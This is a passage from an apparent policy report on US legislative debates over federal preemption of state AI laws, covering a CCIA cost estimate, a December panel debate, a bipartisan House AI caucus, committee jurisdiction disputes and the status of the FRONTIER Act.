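The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, most of which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place.

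*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate between supporters and opponents of preemption in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers of the CCIA wanted a consistent national standard. Alan Butler of EPIC, a privacy group, said Congress should match the strongest protections that states had adopted. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, criticised a three-year preemption provision, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit was in the June draft, and the July bill would bind states for longer. But Fiefia also thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is roughly how the July bill divides responsibility. He plans to reintroduce HB 286, and its catastrophic-risk duties would be much more likely to survive under the November outline.

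House members who want a bill have had their own group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, since November. It has more than two dozen members, and its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. They plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus can't hold up or approve legislation, so joining it commits a member to less than sponsoring the FRONTIER Act would. The caucus could still help find Republican votes if Obernolte leaves.

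House Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee. A single committee could then consider the questions that had split the June draft among eight. But in November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to Semafor, which Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee of both chambers. Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer over him as their leader on 1 December, however, and Schumer has not taken a position.

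At the start of December, Trahan was still rewriting the bill. The House version from July will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and she will have to reintroduce it, with or without Obernolte.
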